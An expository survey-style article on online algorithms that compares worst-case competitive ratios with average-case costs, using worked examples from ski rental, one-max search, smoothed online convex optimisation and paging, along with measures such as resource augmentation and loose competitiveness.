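# Worst-case guarantees and average performance in online decision-making

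## Online decisions, the worst case and the average

An online algorithm is a rule that makes each decision using only the input seen so far. A data-centre operator who decides hour by hour how many servers to keep running needs such a rule, and so does a trader who must take or refuse today's price before tomorrow's appears. Computer scientists usually judge these rules by the competitive ratio, which is the rule's cost divided by the cost to a planner who knew the whole input beforehand, taken on the input where the rule compares worst. A bound on this ratio holds for every possible input, but it does not reflect how often each input occurs, so a rule with the best possible ratio may cost more than necessary on the usual inputs. Since about 2018, as Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) recount in the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, researchers have combined worst-case bounds with machine-learned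 predictions. The tension between worst-case and average performance is older than that work, and it appears in a problem with a single decision.

### Ski rental

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy a pair once for B. The season lasts T days, and the skier learns T only when it ends. Someone who knew T in advance would rent throughout a season shorter than B and buy on the first morning of a longer one, and would pay

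OPT(T) = min(T, B).

This is the offline optimum, the best result open to someone who knows the whole input.

The online skier has much less to go on. Each morning brings only the news that the season is not over yet, so a deterministic rule (one that tosses no coins) comes down to a single number k, the rent to pay before buying. Fujiwara and Iwama, in *Average-Case Competitive Analyses for Ski-Rental Problems*, treat time as continuous, which avoids some rounding, and write the cost as

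ALG(k, T) = T if T ≤ k, and k + B if T > k.

In *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, Karlin, Manasse and colleagues consider the same choice in a computer, where a process is waiting for a lock. The process can keep checking the lock, which uses more processor time the longer it waits, or it can give up the processor and use a fixed amount of time to restart later.

### The competitive ratio and the adversary

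For a problem with costs, the competitive ratio of an algorithm ALG is

CR(ALG) = the supremum, over all inputs I, of ALG(I) / OPT(I).

The supremum is the largest value, or the limit the values approach if no input attains it. For a problem with rewards, the ratio is the infimum of ALG(I) / OPT(I), the smallest fraction of the optimum that the rule collects on any input. Cost ratios are thus at least 1 and reward ratios at most 1. Many authors invert the reward ratio so that both kinds are at least 1. Zhao and colleagues do this, as does *Asymptotically Robust Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Preemptive FIFO Buffer Management* (2026).

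Some papers also allow an additive constant. In the definition that Karlin and colleagues use, an algorithm is c-competitive if some constant a satisfies

ALG(I) ≤ c · OPT(I) + a for every input I,

where a may not depend on I. With a = 0 the guarantee is strict, and the ratios below are strict.

None of these definitions contains a probability. Researchers often describe the supremum as the choice of an adversary, an imagined opponent who knows the rule and picks the input on which it does worst. The adversary can work out every decision of a deterministic rule in advance, but not those of a randomized one. If the adversary must fix the input before the random draws, the best randomized ski-rental rule has an expected ratio of e/(e−1), about 1.58. The adversary also needs a free choice of inputs. Fujiwara and Iwama suggest that researchers long avoided average-case versions of the ratio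 because a known distribution restricts this choice and may "destroy the essence of online games".

Sleator and Tarjan's *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules* (1985) showed a practical advantage of doing without probabilities. It considered how best to reorder a list after each search, when searches start at the front and finding the item in position i takes i steps. Earlier theory assumed independent random requests and favoured "transpose", which swaps the item just found with the one ahead of it. In practice, the cruder "move-to-front" rule, which moves the item straight to the front, did much better. This seems to be partly because real requests cluster, which the independence assumption rules out. Sleator and Tarjan proved that on every sequence of requests, move-to-front takes at most twice as many steps as any other algorithm, even one given the whole sequence in advance.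 Transpose has no such bound. If requests alternate between the last two items, those items keep trading places, and every search runs nearly the full length of the list. Worst-case analysis identified the better rule here, while average-case analysis favoured the worse one because it assumed the wrong distribution.

### Why 2 is the best possible ratio for ski rental

The break-even rule sets k = B, so the skier rents until the rent paid equals the price of a pair of skis, then buys. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, credit the rule to *Competitive snoopy caching* (1988), by Karlin, Manasse, Rudolph and a colleague. The rule never costs more than twice OPT. If T ≤ B, the skier only rents and pays T, which is the optimum. If T > B, the skier pays B in rent and B for the skis, while the optimum is B.

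No deterministic rule does better. Whatever k the skier picks, the adversary ends the season just after the purchase. The skier has then paid k + B for a season of length k (plus a moment), and the optimum is min(k, B). But

k + B = min(k, B) + max(k, B) ≥ 2 · min(k, B),

with equality only at k = B. A skier who never buys does not escape either, because the rent grows with T while the optimum stays at B.

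Counting in whole days lowers the worst-case ratio slightly. A skier who buys on the morning of day k pays k − 1 + B if the season ends that evening, and the worst-case ratio is smallest at k = B, where it equals 2 − 1/B. In Fujiwara and Iwama's example, a rental costs $100 and a pair of skis costs $1,000, so a skier who rents nine times and buys on the tenth trip has a worst-case ratio of 1.9.

The break-even rule never costs more than OPT + B, so it is 1-competitive if the definition allows an additive constant a = B. The lower bound of 2 holds only under the strict definition, or for a skier who faces season after season, so that the total loss eventually exceeds any constant. *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* (2026) extends its lower bounds for one of its problems in the same way, by repeating the bad input many times, far apart in time.

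### Average cost and its two ratios

The average cost of an algorithm is its expected cost, E[ALG(I)], when the input I follows a stated distribution D. In *Expert-Calibrated Learning for Online Optimization with Switching Costs*, Li, Yang and Ren (2022) define both average cost and the competitive ratio, and point out that a lower value of one does not imply a lower value of the other.

In an example from Kim and Fan, skis cost 3, and the season lasts one day with probability 0.8 and five days with probability 0.2. The expected optimal cost is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Buying on day 2 costs 1 in the short season and 1 + 3 in the long one, which averages 1.6. Kim and Fan compute this average for every buying day, and the ratios in the table follow from the same cost formula.

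| Buy on the morning of | Average cost | E[ALG] / E[OPT] | E[ALG / OPT] | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 3.0 | 2.14 | 2.60 | 3 |
| Day 2 | 1.6 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 2 |
| Day 3 | 1.8 | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| Day 4 | 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 2 |
| Day 5 | 2.2 | 1.57 | 1.27 | 2.33 |
| Never | 1.8 | 1.29 | 1.13 | unbounded |

Buying on day 3 gives the best competitive ratio, and buying on day 2 gives the lowest average cost. A strategy of never buying has the same averages as buying on day 3, but its worst case is unbounded.

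The two middle columns are both "average ratios", and papers report one or the other. The ratio of averages, E[ALG]/E[OPT], always ranks algorithms in the same order as average cost, because E[OPT] is the same for all of them. The average of ratios, E[ALG/OPT], takes the ratio on each input before averaging, so an input with a small optimum counts as much as one with a large optimum. The ratio of averages is also an average of the individual ratios, but it weights each input in proportion to its optimum. Neither can therefore exceed the competitive ratio, whatever the distribution.

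Minimising the average of ratios can still lead to different behaviour from minimising the average cost. Fujiwara and Iwama minimise the average of ratios for exponentially distributed seasons. With B = 10 and a mean season of 20 days, their result is that the skier should rent for between 4 and 5 days and then buy. Buying at once gives the lowest average cost, because the expected remaining season is always 20 days, however long the skier has waited. It costs 10, while waiting 4.5 days first raises the average to about 12. But buying at once makes the average of ratios infinite, because the skier spends 10 even in very short seasons, when the optimal cost is close to zero.

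Mądry and Panigrahi, in *The Semi-stochastic Ski-rental Problem*, find the opposite problem with the ratio of averages. If nearly every season has length zero, those seasons add nothing to either expected cost, and the ratio depends entirely on the rare seasons that remain. Mądry and Panigrahi want to know how much an algorithm must learn about the distribution to perform well, and under this measure, very unlikely seasons could make the required amount unlimited. They therefore use the average of ratios. For someone who pays for many seasons, though, the ratio of averages is the natural choice because it tracks total spending.

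### Two further problems

One-max search is a problem with rewards in which a seller sees prices one at a time, each between known limits L and U, and must accept exactly one. The seller cannot go back to a refused price and must take the last price if they have refused all the others. The optimum is the highest price in the sequence, and the competitive ratio is the smallest possible value of the accepted price divided by the optimum. Any strategy gets at least L/U of the optimum.

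The two average ratios can differ greatly in this setting, as examples in *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio* (Ezra, Leonardi and colleagues, 2022) show. In one example, the first price is 1, and the second is 10,000 with probability 0.01 and 0.0001 otherwise. A seller who always takes the first price gets the best one 99% of the time, so the average of ratios is about 0.99. But the expected optimum is about 101, so the ratio of averages is below 0.01. In another example, the first price is again 1, and the second is 102 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. Waiting for the second price earns 1.02 on average, about half the expected optimum, but the average of ratios is only 0.01. A seller who dislikes risk would probably not wait, since doing so earns on average only 0.02 more than taking the first price.

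Smoothed online convex optimisation replaces the single irrevocable choice with a long series of adjustable ones. At each step t a cost function fₜ arrives, the decision-maker picks an action xₜ, and the total bill is

the sum over t of fₜ(xₜ) + m(xₜ, xₜ₋₁).

The first term is the operating cost, which many papers call the hitting cost. It is convex, meaning that the cost of a weighted average of two actions is never more than the same weighted average of their costs. The second term is the switching cost, a penalty for moving away from the previous action. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives two common choices for it, the distance ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ and half its square. In the data-centre application that motivates *A Tale of Two Metrics* (Andrew, Barman and colleagues, 2015), xₜ describes the active servers, fₜ combines energy use with delay, and the switching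 cost covers putting servers to sleep, waking them and moving data between them.

Studies of the competitive ratio of this problem normally let the decision-maker see fₜ before choosing xₜ, but not the next function, so it can't know whether it will have to undo a move. Sometimes this missing information makes no difference. Suppose the switching cost is the distance moved, and each operating cost rises by at least α for every unit of distance from its minimum. Zhang and colleagues prove that moving straight to each minimum, ignoring switching costs, has a competitive ratio of max(1, 2/α). This follows from the triangle inequality, because stopping a distance d short of the minimum saves at most 2d in movement, d on the way in and d on the way out, and adds at least αd in operating cost. When α is at least 2, the ratio is 1, so even a planner with full knowledge can't do better.

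### Conservativeness cost

Let ALG be an algorithm that someone has chosen for its competitive ratio, and let inputs follow a distribution D. Its conservativeness cost is

E[ALG(I)] − min E[A(I)],

where the minimum runs over all online algorithms A, including those designed with full knowledge of D. For rewards the two terms change places.

The comparison is with the best online algorithm because part of the gap to OPT is unavoidable without knowing the future. In Kim and Fan's example, the day-3 rule averages 1.8 and the optimum 1.4. No online rule averages less than 1.6, so 0.2 of the 0.4 gap is unavoidable. The other 0.2 is the conservativeness cost. For the steep operating costs with α ≥ 2, the conservativeness cost is zero under every distribution. When several algorithms tie for the best ratio, the conservativeness cost depends on which one the designer picked.

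This is a working definition, and the literature uses "conservative" loosely. Li and colleagues call the competitive ratio a "conservative metric", while Zhao and colleagues apply the word to algorithms that ignore predictable structure. The word has an exact and unrelated meaning in paging, the problem of choosing which data to keep in a fast memory with room for k pages. *Access Graphs Results for LRU versus FIFO under Relative Worst Order Analysis* (2012) defines a paging algorithm as conservative if it fetches a missing page at most k times during any run of consecutive requests for k or fewer distinct pages.

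## Why a rule built for the worst case costs more on ordinary cases

In Kim and Fan's example, the rule with the best competitive ratio cost 0.2 more on average than the cheapest rule. An example with longer seasons shows what causes such a difference and why improving the ratio further can raise the average cost.

### Seasons of 20 or 300 days

In this example, skis cost B = 100, time is continuous, and a season lasts 20 days with probability 0.9 and 300 days with probability 0.1. Real inputs can also fall into short and long groups. Karlin and colleagues describe computers with several processors, each holding its own copy of some shared data. A processor that keeps changing the data can broadcast every change, which is like renting, or cancel the other copies and have them restored later, which is like buying. In traces of real programs, the runs of changes were either very short or very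 long.

The optimum is 20 in a short season and 100 in a long one, so the average optimum is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28. A skier who rents for k days before buying, with k between 20 and 300, averages

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (k + 100) = 28 + 0.1k.

The break-even rule has k = 100 and averages 38. Renting for 20 days and then buying averages 30. No online rule does better, since buying before day 20 costs at least 100 in every season and never buying averages 48. The conservativeness cost of the break-even rule is therefore 8. However, its competitive ratio is 2, compared with 6 for the 20-day rule, under which a season that ends just after day 20 costs 120 instead of 20.

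The 8 comes entirely from the long season, where the break-even skier rents for another 80 days before buying. In the short season both rules cost 20, which is the optimum. Someone who knew the distribution would realise just after day 20 that the season was going to last 300 days. The break-even skier keeps renting because the season might end on day 40, for instance, in which case buying on day 20 would have cost three times the optimum. Under this distribution no season ends between day 20 and day 100, so the extra rent brings no benefit.

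### The best randomised rule

A skier who picks the buying time at random can bring the worst expected ratio down from 2 to e/(e−1), about 1.58. Let p(t) be the probability density of buying at time t, and let P(t) be the probability of having bought by then. If the season ends at T ≤ B, the expected cost is

C(T) = ∫₀ᵀ (t + B) p(t) dt + T · (1 − P(T)).

The integral covers the cases in which the skier has bought, and the last term covers those in which the skier is still renting. Karlin and colleagues found the rule by requiring the ratio to be the same for every season length, so that C(T) = c · T for some constant c. Differentiating once gives

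B · p(T) + 1 − P(T) = c.

The left side is the cost of making the season slightly longer: the rent, if the skier is still renting, plus the price of skis times the rate of buying at that moment. Differentiating again gives B · p′(T) = p(T), so the density grows in proportion to e^(T/B). Since the total probability on [0, B] must be 1,

p(t) = e^(t/B) / (B(e − 1)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ B.

Setting T = 0 in the first derivative gives c = B · p(0) + 1 = e/(e−1).

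Direct integration confirms the result. The integral in C(T) is T · e^(T/B)/(e−1) and the renting term is T · (e − e^(T/B))/(e−1). Their sum is T · e/(e−1). In seasons longer than B, the skier has always bought by day B, so the expected cost stays at B · e/(e−1) and the optimal cost stays at B.

This skier therefore pays e/(e−1) times the optimum in every season, however easy. The average cost under any distribution is also e/(e−1) times the average optimum. Here the average optimum is 28, so the average cost is 1.582 × 28 = 44.3.

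| Rule | 20-day season | 300-day season | Average cost | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent 20 days, then buy | 20 | 120 | 30 | 6 |
| Break-even | 20 | 200 | 38 | 2 |
| Best randomised rule | 31.6 | 158.2 | 44.3 | 1.58 |

In this table, a better ratio always comes with a worse average. The break-even rule is optimal in short seasons but costs twice as much as necessary in long ones. Compared with break-even, the randomised rule saves 41.8 in a long season and adds 11.6 to a short one, but short seasons are nine times as common, so its average cost is higher. If long seasons made up more than about 22% of the total, the randomised rule would have the lower average.

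The constant ratio also holds only in expectation. In about one short season in eight, the randomised skier buys before day 20 and pays at least five times the optimum. Dinitz, Im and colleagues calculate in *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) that when the season lasts B/2 days, the randomised skier has more than a 37% chance of paying over twice the optimum. The break-even skier never pays more than twice the optimum.

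Dinitz and colleagues also work out the best randomised rule for a skier who refuses to pay more than γ times the optimum. Such a skier cannot buy before day B/(γ − 1), which is day 20 when γ = 6, so the short season again costs exactly 20. Their formula gives a worst expected ratio of 1.599, barely above the lowest possible ratio of 1.582, yet the average cost in the example falls from 44.3 to 34.0. Accepting a slightly higher ratio thus avoids most of the randomised rule's conservativeness cost. The saving is this large only because the period in which the skier cannot buy happens to cover the whole of the usual season.

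### Yao's principle and the hardest distribution

Why can't a cleverer randomised rule beat e/(e−1)? The standard proof uses a principle that Andrew Yao published in 1977, which connects worst-case ratios with average costs. Suppose that a randomised rule R has competitive ratio c. Its expected cost on every input I is then at most c · OPT(I), and averaging over any distribution D gives

E[R(I)] ≤ c · E[OPT(I)].

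A randomised rule is a random choice among deterministic rules, so its average cost is a weighted average of theirs. At least one deterministic rule must do as well as R or better. Hence, for every distribution D,

c ≥ min E[A(I)] / E[OPT(I)],

where the minimum runs over deterministic online rules A, including those tuned to D. To show that no randomised rule has a ratio below c, it is enough to find one distribution under which no deterministic rule averages less than c times the average optimum.

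For ski rental, exponentially distributed seasons with mean B serve this purpose. University of Illinois' *Lecture 26* (2020) does the calculation for someone deciding when to stop waiting for an elevator and take the stairs. In terms of skis, the season lasts beyond day t with probability e^(−t/B). A skier who buys after k days pays an average of B(1 − e^(−k/B)) in rent and B · e^(−k/B) for skis, which add up to B for every k. However long the season has lasted, the expected remaining rent is B, the price of skis, so it makes no difference when or whether the skier buys. The average optimum is B(1 − 1/e), and dividing B by this gives e/(e−1).

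The conservativeness cost is zero under this distribution. With B = 100, every online rule averages 100, including the break-even rule, the randomised rule and even the reckless rule of never buying. The gap between 100 and the average optimum of 63.2 comes entirely from not knowing the future.

The same inequality also limits how badly a rule tuned to a known distribution can do. Because a randomised rule with ratio e/(e−1) exists, Karlin and colleagues concluded that, for any known distribution, the best fixed buying time costs on average at most e/(e−1) times the average optimum. Only the hardest distributions reach this bound, but a skier using the best randomised rule pays the same multiple of the average optimum under every distribution, including the easier ones.

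Yao's principle is often an equality, meaning that the best worst-case ratio equals the ratio achieved on the hardest input distribution by a rule tuned to it. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Here one player picks a distribution over rules and the other picks a distribution over inputs, and under suitable conditions the order in which they commit doesn't matter. Kesselheim, Molinaro and colleagues (2026) use this to design algorithms in *Online Algorithms via Minimax and Posterior Matching*. They show, for inputs up to a fixed length, that if every distribution has an online algorithm that knows it and comes within a factor α of the average optimum, then a single randomised algorithm achieves α on every input. The proof only shows that this algorithm exists, so finding it may take further work.

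For a known distribution of season lengths, the ski-rental rule of Kesselheim and colleagues rents until a starting time t₀. From then until day B, the probability of having bought equals the current probability that the season will last at least B days, given that it has lasted this long. They choose t₀ to minimise the average cost and prove that this cost is at most e/(e−1) times the average optimal cost. In the two-season example, the probability of a long season is 0.1 up to day 20 and 1 after that. The best t₀ is just after day 20, so the rule is to rent for 20 days and then buy. For exponential seasons with mean B, every t₀ up to day B is equally good.

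Exponential seasons with other means show how the conservativeness cost changes away from the hardest distribution. The skis again cost 100.

| Mean season | Average optimum | Lowest online average | Break-even | Best randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 43.2 | 50 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| 100 days | 63.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 days | 78.7 | 100 | 139.3 | 124.5 |

If the mean is 50 days, the cheapest plan is never to buy, and the randomised skier often buys too soon. If the mean is 200 days, the cheapest plan is to buy at once. The break-even skier then waits far too long, and the randomised rule has both a better competitive ratio and a lower average cost than the break-even rule.

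### What happens when the short season is slightly longer

The rule "rent 20 days, then buy" is the cheapest for the two-season distribution, but this depends heavily on short seasons lasting 20 days. If they last 22, the skier buys after 20 days in every season and pays 120 each time, so the average cost rises from 30 to 120. Buying on the first morning would cost only 100. The break-even rule's average cost rises from 38 to 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 200 = 39.8, and the best randomised rule's from 44.3 to 47.1.

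The capped rule that averaged 34.0 also loses its advantage in a 22-day season. The season outlasts the period in which the skier may not buy, so the average rises to 47.6, slightly worse than the ordinary randomised rule's.

Much of the loss comes from fitting the purchase day too closely to the estimated season length. A skier who rents for 25 days before buying pays an average of 30.5 if short seasons last 20 days and 32.3 if they last 22. The extra five days of rent add only 0.5 to the average cost and protect against a modest error in the estimate. They would not help if short seasons lasted 26 days, and the original distribution does not indicate how large the margin should be. The break-even rule needs no estimate, because its ratio of 2 holds for every season length.

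### The square-root threshold in one-max search

A seller in one-max search faces the same conflict. Let prices lie between L = 10 and U = 40, and suppose that the seller accepts the first price of at least θ. There are two ways to do badly. The best price may fall just short of θ, leaving the seller with a last price of 10, a fraction L/θ of the optimum. Or the seller may accept θ just before a price of 40 appears, which gives θ/U. These fractions are equal when

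θ = √(LU) = 20,

and both are then √(L/U) = 1/2. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, give this as the best deterministic rule. The adversary can prove that no other does better by opening with a price of 20. If the seller accepts, the next price is 40. If the seller refuses, every later price is 10.

On a day when the prices are 12, 16, 20, 28 and 36, a seller using the square-root rule accepts 20 and misses 36. The seller would do this even if prices had climbed to 36 every day for a year, because the threshold depends only on L and U. Suppose that on 90% of days the prices are 12, 20, 28 and 36, and on the other 10% they are 12, 20 and 10. The square-root seller always earns 20. A seller who waits for 36 earns an average of 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 10 = 33.4, which is the highest average possible for an online seller, so the conservativeness cost is 33.4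 − 20 = 13.4.

As in the ski example, a small change in prices can make the tuned rule perform much worse. If the good days peak at 35 and then close at 10, a seller who holds out for at least 36 ends every day with 10, while the square-root seller still earns 20.

### Does the best worst-case rule have to be poor on average?

Complaints about worst-case design are common. Benomar and Perchet call competitive analysis "often overly pessimistic", and *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (Cardas, Perotin and Simon, 2026) treats pessimism as one of the method's main problems. The argument is that choosing the rule with the best ratio on the worst inputs forces decisions that a rule tuned to ordinary inputs would avoid. Because the inputs that justify those decisions are rare, the argument goes, the rule costs more on average than necessary, and the designer would save money by using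 the tuned rule.

The examples above satisfy every step, but none of the steps after the designer's choice holds in general.

A rule can have a low competitive ratio without making wasteful decisions. In smoothed online convex optimisation with sufficiently steep operating costs, moving straight to each minimum is optimal on every input, so the rule with the best guarantee also performs best on ordinary inputs. In other problems, several rules share the best ratio, and only some of them are wasteful. Suppose that a ski resort sometimes announces, always truthfully, on the first morning that it will stay open for at least 100 days. One skier ignores the announcements and always follows the break-even rule. Another buys at once after an announcement and follows the break-even rule otherwise. Both rules have a competitive ratio of 2, because either skier can still pay twice the optimum in a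 season without an announcement. After an announcement, the first skier pays 200 and the second pays 100. Because the ratio depends only on the hardest inputs, a designer who considers nothing else has no reason to prefer the second skier's rule.

Some published algorithms perform worse than their worst-case guarantees require. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, studied established rules for ski rental and one-max search that use a prediction and have the best possible worst-case guarantees. They found that for some individual predictions, other rules do better without weakening those guarantees. Benomar and Perchet likewise describe a family of ski-rental rules with identical guarantees for perfect and for arbitrarily bad predictions, but different average costs. In such cases, the poor average comes from the choice of rule,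 since another rule with the same guarantee would do better on average.

Difficult inputs can also be common. When season lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 110 days and skis cost 100, the break-even rule costs 106.0 on average and the best randomised rule 103.9, while the lowest possible average is 100. A designer facing this distribution would gain little from tuning. The gain depends on how close the actual distribution is to a hardest one, which can be hard to tell from individual seasons. For example, exponential seasons with a mean of 100 form a hardest distribution, even though many of them are short and easy. This is because the skier never learns anything useful from the season having continued.

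Inferring a possible saving from a high conservativeness cost assumes that the designer knows the distribution. Without that knowledge, the cost remains but the designer may be unable to avoid it, and an attempt based on a wrong estimate can raise the average from 30 to 120.

A skier who faces many seasons can learn from past ones. Karlin and colleagues show that if the distribution stays fixed, a rule that keeps statistics on past inputs and repeatedly recalculates the best buying time approaches the cost of the best fixed rule. They also propose a simpler rule that uses only the last season. If that season lasted no more than B days, the skier follows the break-even rule in the next one, and otherwise buys at once. This is 3-competitive over a sequence of seasons, because the optimal cost of the earlier long season covers the cost of buying too early in the next. In the two-season example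 with independent seasons, it averages 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 100 = 44.2, which is worse than break-even's 38, because the last season provides no information about the next. It suits the computer traces better, because runs of changes varied greatly between programs but very little within one, so the last run was a good guide to the next.

According to *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018), a skier who knows only the mean season length μ can achieve a ratio, averaged over seasons, of 1 + μ/(2B(e − 2)), provided that μ is below about 0.84B. The skier does this by choosing when to buy from a density proportional to e^(t/B) − 1, which makes early purchases less likely than under the usual randomised rule. The expected ratio rises steadily from 1 in very short seasons to 1.70 in seasons of B days or more. In the two-season example this rule averages 37.5. It beats break-even on both average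 cost and worst expected ratio, although its guarantee, unlike break-even's, holds only in expectation.

Cardas and colleagues make no assumption about how long seasons usually last. In their model the adversary still chooses any season length T, but the skier receives one signal at a time drawn uniformly at random between 0 and T. Only the signal's timing carries information. An early signal is more likely in a short season, so it is a reason to keep renting. With B = 100, under one of their simple rules the skier never buys if the signal comes before day 11.7, buys on day 100 if it comes between days 11.7 and 37.2, and buys on day 37.2 if it has not come by then. The worst expected ratio is about 1.49, compared with 2 for a deterministic rule without a signal, and the average cost in the two-season example is 32.9. The guarantee depends on the signal's timing being random in the way described.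 Predictions can provide much more information about the season than such a signal, but they may come with no assurance of accuracy.

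## What the competitive ratio leaves out, and measures that put it back

A competitive ratio of 2 is low enough to be useful, because it guarantees that a skier will spend at most twice the optimum. The same method gives much larger ratios for paging, the problem of choosing which pages of data to keep in a computer's fast memory. If the memory holds 500 pages, no deterministic rule has a ratio below 500, yet on requests recorded from a real computer, a common rule stayed within 2.5 times the optimum. Researchers have responded by proposing many other measures, which correct different faults of the ratio, and most require more assumptions about the input.

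### Paging and its classical bounds

A computer keeps most of its data in a large, slow memory and copies some of it into a small, fast cache with room for k pages. A program requests one page at a time. If the page isn't in the cache, the request is a fault, and the computer must fetch the page and, if the cache is full, evict another to make room. An online algorithm chooses which page to evict without knowing future requests, and the goal is to have as few faults as possible. Least-recently-used (LRU) evicts the page that has gone longest without a request, and first-in-first-out (FIFO) evicts the page that entered the cache earliest. If all the requests were known in advance, evicting the page whose next request is furthest away would minimize faults.

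An adversary with only k + 1 pages can make a deterministic rule fault on every request by always requesting the one page missing from the cache. When the planner faults, it can evict any of the k pages in its cache, and at least one of them does not appear in the next k − 1 requests. If it evicts that page, it does not fault during those requests. The planner therefore faults at most once in every k requests, so the ratio is at least k.

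LRU does no worse than this. We can show this by dividing the requests into phases, each as long as possible without containing more than k different pages. LRU faults at most k times in a phase, because it keeps a page until requests for k other pages have come in. Each phase plus the first request of the next contains k + 1 different pages, which do not all fit in the cache, so the optimum faults at least about once per phase. FIFO also has a ratio of exactly k. In *Competitive Paging Algorithms* (1991), Fiat, Karp and colleagues credit both results to Sleator and Tarjan.

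Randomised rules can do much better. Suppose that each request is equally likely to be for any of k + 1 pages. Every online rule then faults with probability at least 1/(k + 1) on each request. After i different pages have appeared in a phase, the next request is for a new one with probability (k + 1 − i)/(k + 1). Adding up the expected waits gives an average phase length of (k + 1) · H_k, where

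H_k = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k.

An online rule therefore averages at least H_k faults per phase, while the optimum needs one. By Yao's principle, no randomised rule has a ratio below H_k, which grows like the logarithm of k and is 5.2 for k = 100. The marking algorithm of Fiat and colleagues marks each page on request, evicts a random unmarked page, and clears the marks when every page in the cache has one. Young's *On-Line Paging against Adversarially Biased Random Inputs* gives its ratio as 2H_k − 1, less than twice this bound, and two more complicated rules achieve H_k exactly.

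### Measured ratios

In *On-Line Caching as Cache Size Varies*, Young compared paging rules on a sequence of 692,057 requests for 642 pages, recorded while a computer was compiling a program, copying a disk and running two network processes. LRU's faults stayed below 2.5 times the optimum at every cache size, and Young saw "little room for improvement over LRU". The marking algorithm's much lower theoretical ratio therefore had little practical value on this sequence.

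*Neural Paging* (2026) reports a more recent test with a cache of 8 pages. It used simulated requests in which a few pages are very popular and the set of pages in use shifts over time.

| Rule | Fault rate | Faults relative to optimum | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 0.121 | 1 | 1 |
| LRU | 0.226 | 1.9 | 8 |
| FIFO | 0.276 | 2.3 | 8 |
| Evict a random page | 0.280 | 2.3 | 8 |
| Evict the least frequently used page | 0.577 | 4.8 | unbounded |

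One recording from around 1990 and one simulation are limited evidence, and the simulation had regular patterns built in. But in both, LRU had about twice as many page faults as the optimum, and Young reports in *The K-Server Dual and Loose Competitiveness for Paging* that good rules usually stay within a small constant factor of the optimum in practice.

### Three separate complaints

The competitive ratio predicts costs badly. It is based on the worst case, in which a deterministic paging rule can fault on every request, and Roughgarden (2020), in *Resource Augmentation*, calls this prediction "absurdly pessimistic". The ratio also gets worse as the cache grows, whereas in the *Neural Paging* simulation the gap between LRU and the optimum narrowed with larger caches.

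The competitive ratio also ranks rules badly. LRU and FIFO have the same ratio, k, as flush-when-full, a crude rule that empties the whole cache whenever it needs room. The survey *Relative Worst-Order Analysis* (2018) reports that LRU and FIFO are consistently much better than flush-when-full in experiments. Letting LRU see the next few requests helps considerably in practice, but its ratio is still k because the adversary can repeat each request until the look-ahead shows only copies of the current page.

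The remaining complaint is that the competitive ratio does not account for how much each input adds to the total. Suppose that a request normally takes one unit of time and a fault adds 10,000. In one run of a million requests, the optimum faults once and an online rule eight times. The ratio of faults is 8, but the run takes only 7% longer. In another run of the same length, the optimum faults 200,000 times and the rule 400,000 times. The ratio is 2, and the run takes twice as long. The first run is worse by the competitive ratio, even though the rule adds far less time to it. The ratio of averages avoids this problem because it is almost exactly 2 over both runs together, but using it to predict future performance requires some idea of how often each kind of run occurs.

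### Changing the cache size

Sleator and Tarjan proposed comparing LRU with an optimum that has a smaller cache. If LRU has k pages and the optimum has h ≤ k, then, apart from an additive constant,

LRU's faults ≤ k/(k − h + 1) × the optimum's faults.

LRU still faults at most k times in a phase. The requests from the second in one phase through the first in the next include k different pages other than the one that opened the earlier phase. Just after serving that opening page, the optimum's cache of h pages holds at most h − 1 of these k, so the optimum faults at least k − h + 1 times. LRU's faults are therefore bounded by about k/(k − h + 1) times the optimum's. For k = 100, this ratio is 100 if the optimum also has 100 pages, 9.1 if it has 90, and 1.96 if it has 50.

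This result assumes nothing about the requests, but it compares two machines with different cache sizes. Roughgarden suggests choosing a cache size by estimating how much cache the optimum would need to perform acceptably, and then installing about twice as much. The estimate requires workload data, and the method does not help to choose between LRU and FIFO, because they have the same bound.

Loose competitiveness returns to caches of equal size but excuses two kinds of failure. Young (2002), in *On-Line File Caching*, fixes a small fault rate ε that is too low to matter and a small share δ of cache sizes that may go wrong. A rule is loosely c-competitive if, for every sequence and every n, at least (1 − δ)n of the cache sizes from 1 to n satisfy

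faults ≤ max(c × the optimum's faults, ε × the number of requests).

Young proves that every rule with the bound k/(k − h + 1) is loosely c-competitive for c = (e/δ) · ln(e/ε), which does not depend on k. The idea is to compare LRU's faults with k pages and with 2k pages. If doubling the cache reduces the faults by less than half, LRU with k pages has at most twice the faults of LRU with 2k pages, which has at most about twice the faults of the optimum with k pages. LRU is then within a factor of about 4 of the optimum at the same cache size. Doubling cannot reduce the faults by more than half at many cache sizes before the fault rate drops below ε.

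The constants are large. If the guarantee may fail for 10% of cache sizes and a fault rate of 1% counts as negligible, c is about 152, which is no improvement for a cache with fewer than 152 pages. When a fault takes 10,000 times as long as an ordinary request, a 1% fault rate is not negligible, and lowering ε to 0.0001 raises c to about 278. The theorem explains why measured ratios need not grow with the cache, but not why they are close to 2. It also assumes that the requests are not tailored to the cache size, which is reasonable for most programs but not for an attack on a particular machine. The theorem corrects the excess weight that the competitive ratio gives to inputs with few faults, but it does not rank LRU above flush-when-full, because the same bound covers both.

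### Restricting the adversary

In *Beyond competitive analysis* (2000), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou let the adversary choose a probability distribution instead of a particular input, and only from a permitted class. The rule's ratio against this "diffuse adversary" is the smallest c such that, for every distribution D in the class,

E[ALG(I)] ≤ c · E[OPT(I)] + a constant, when I is drawn from D.

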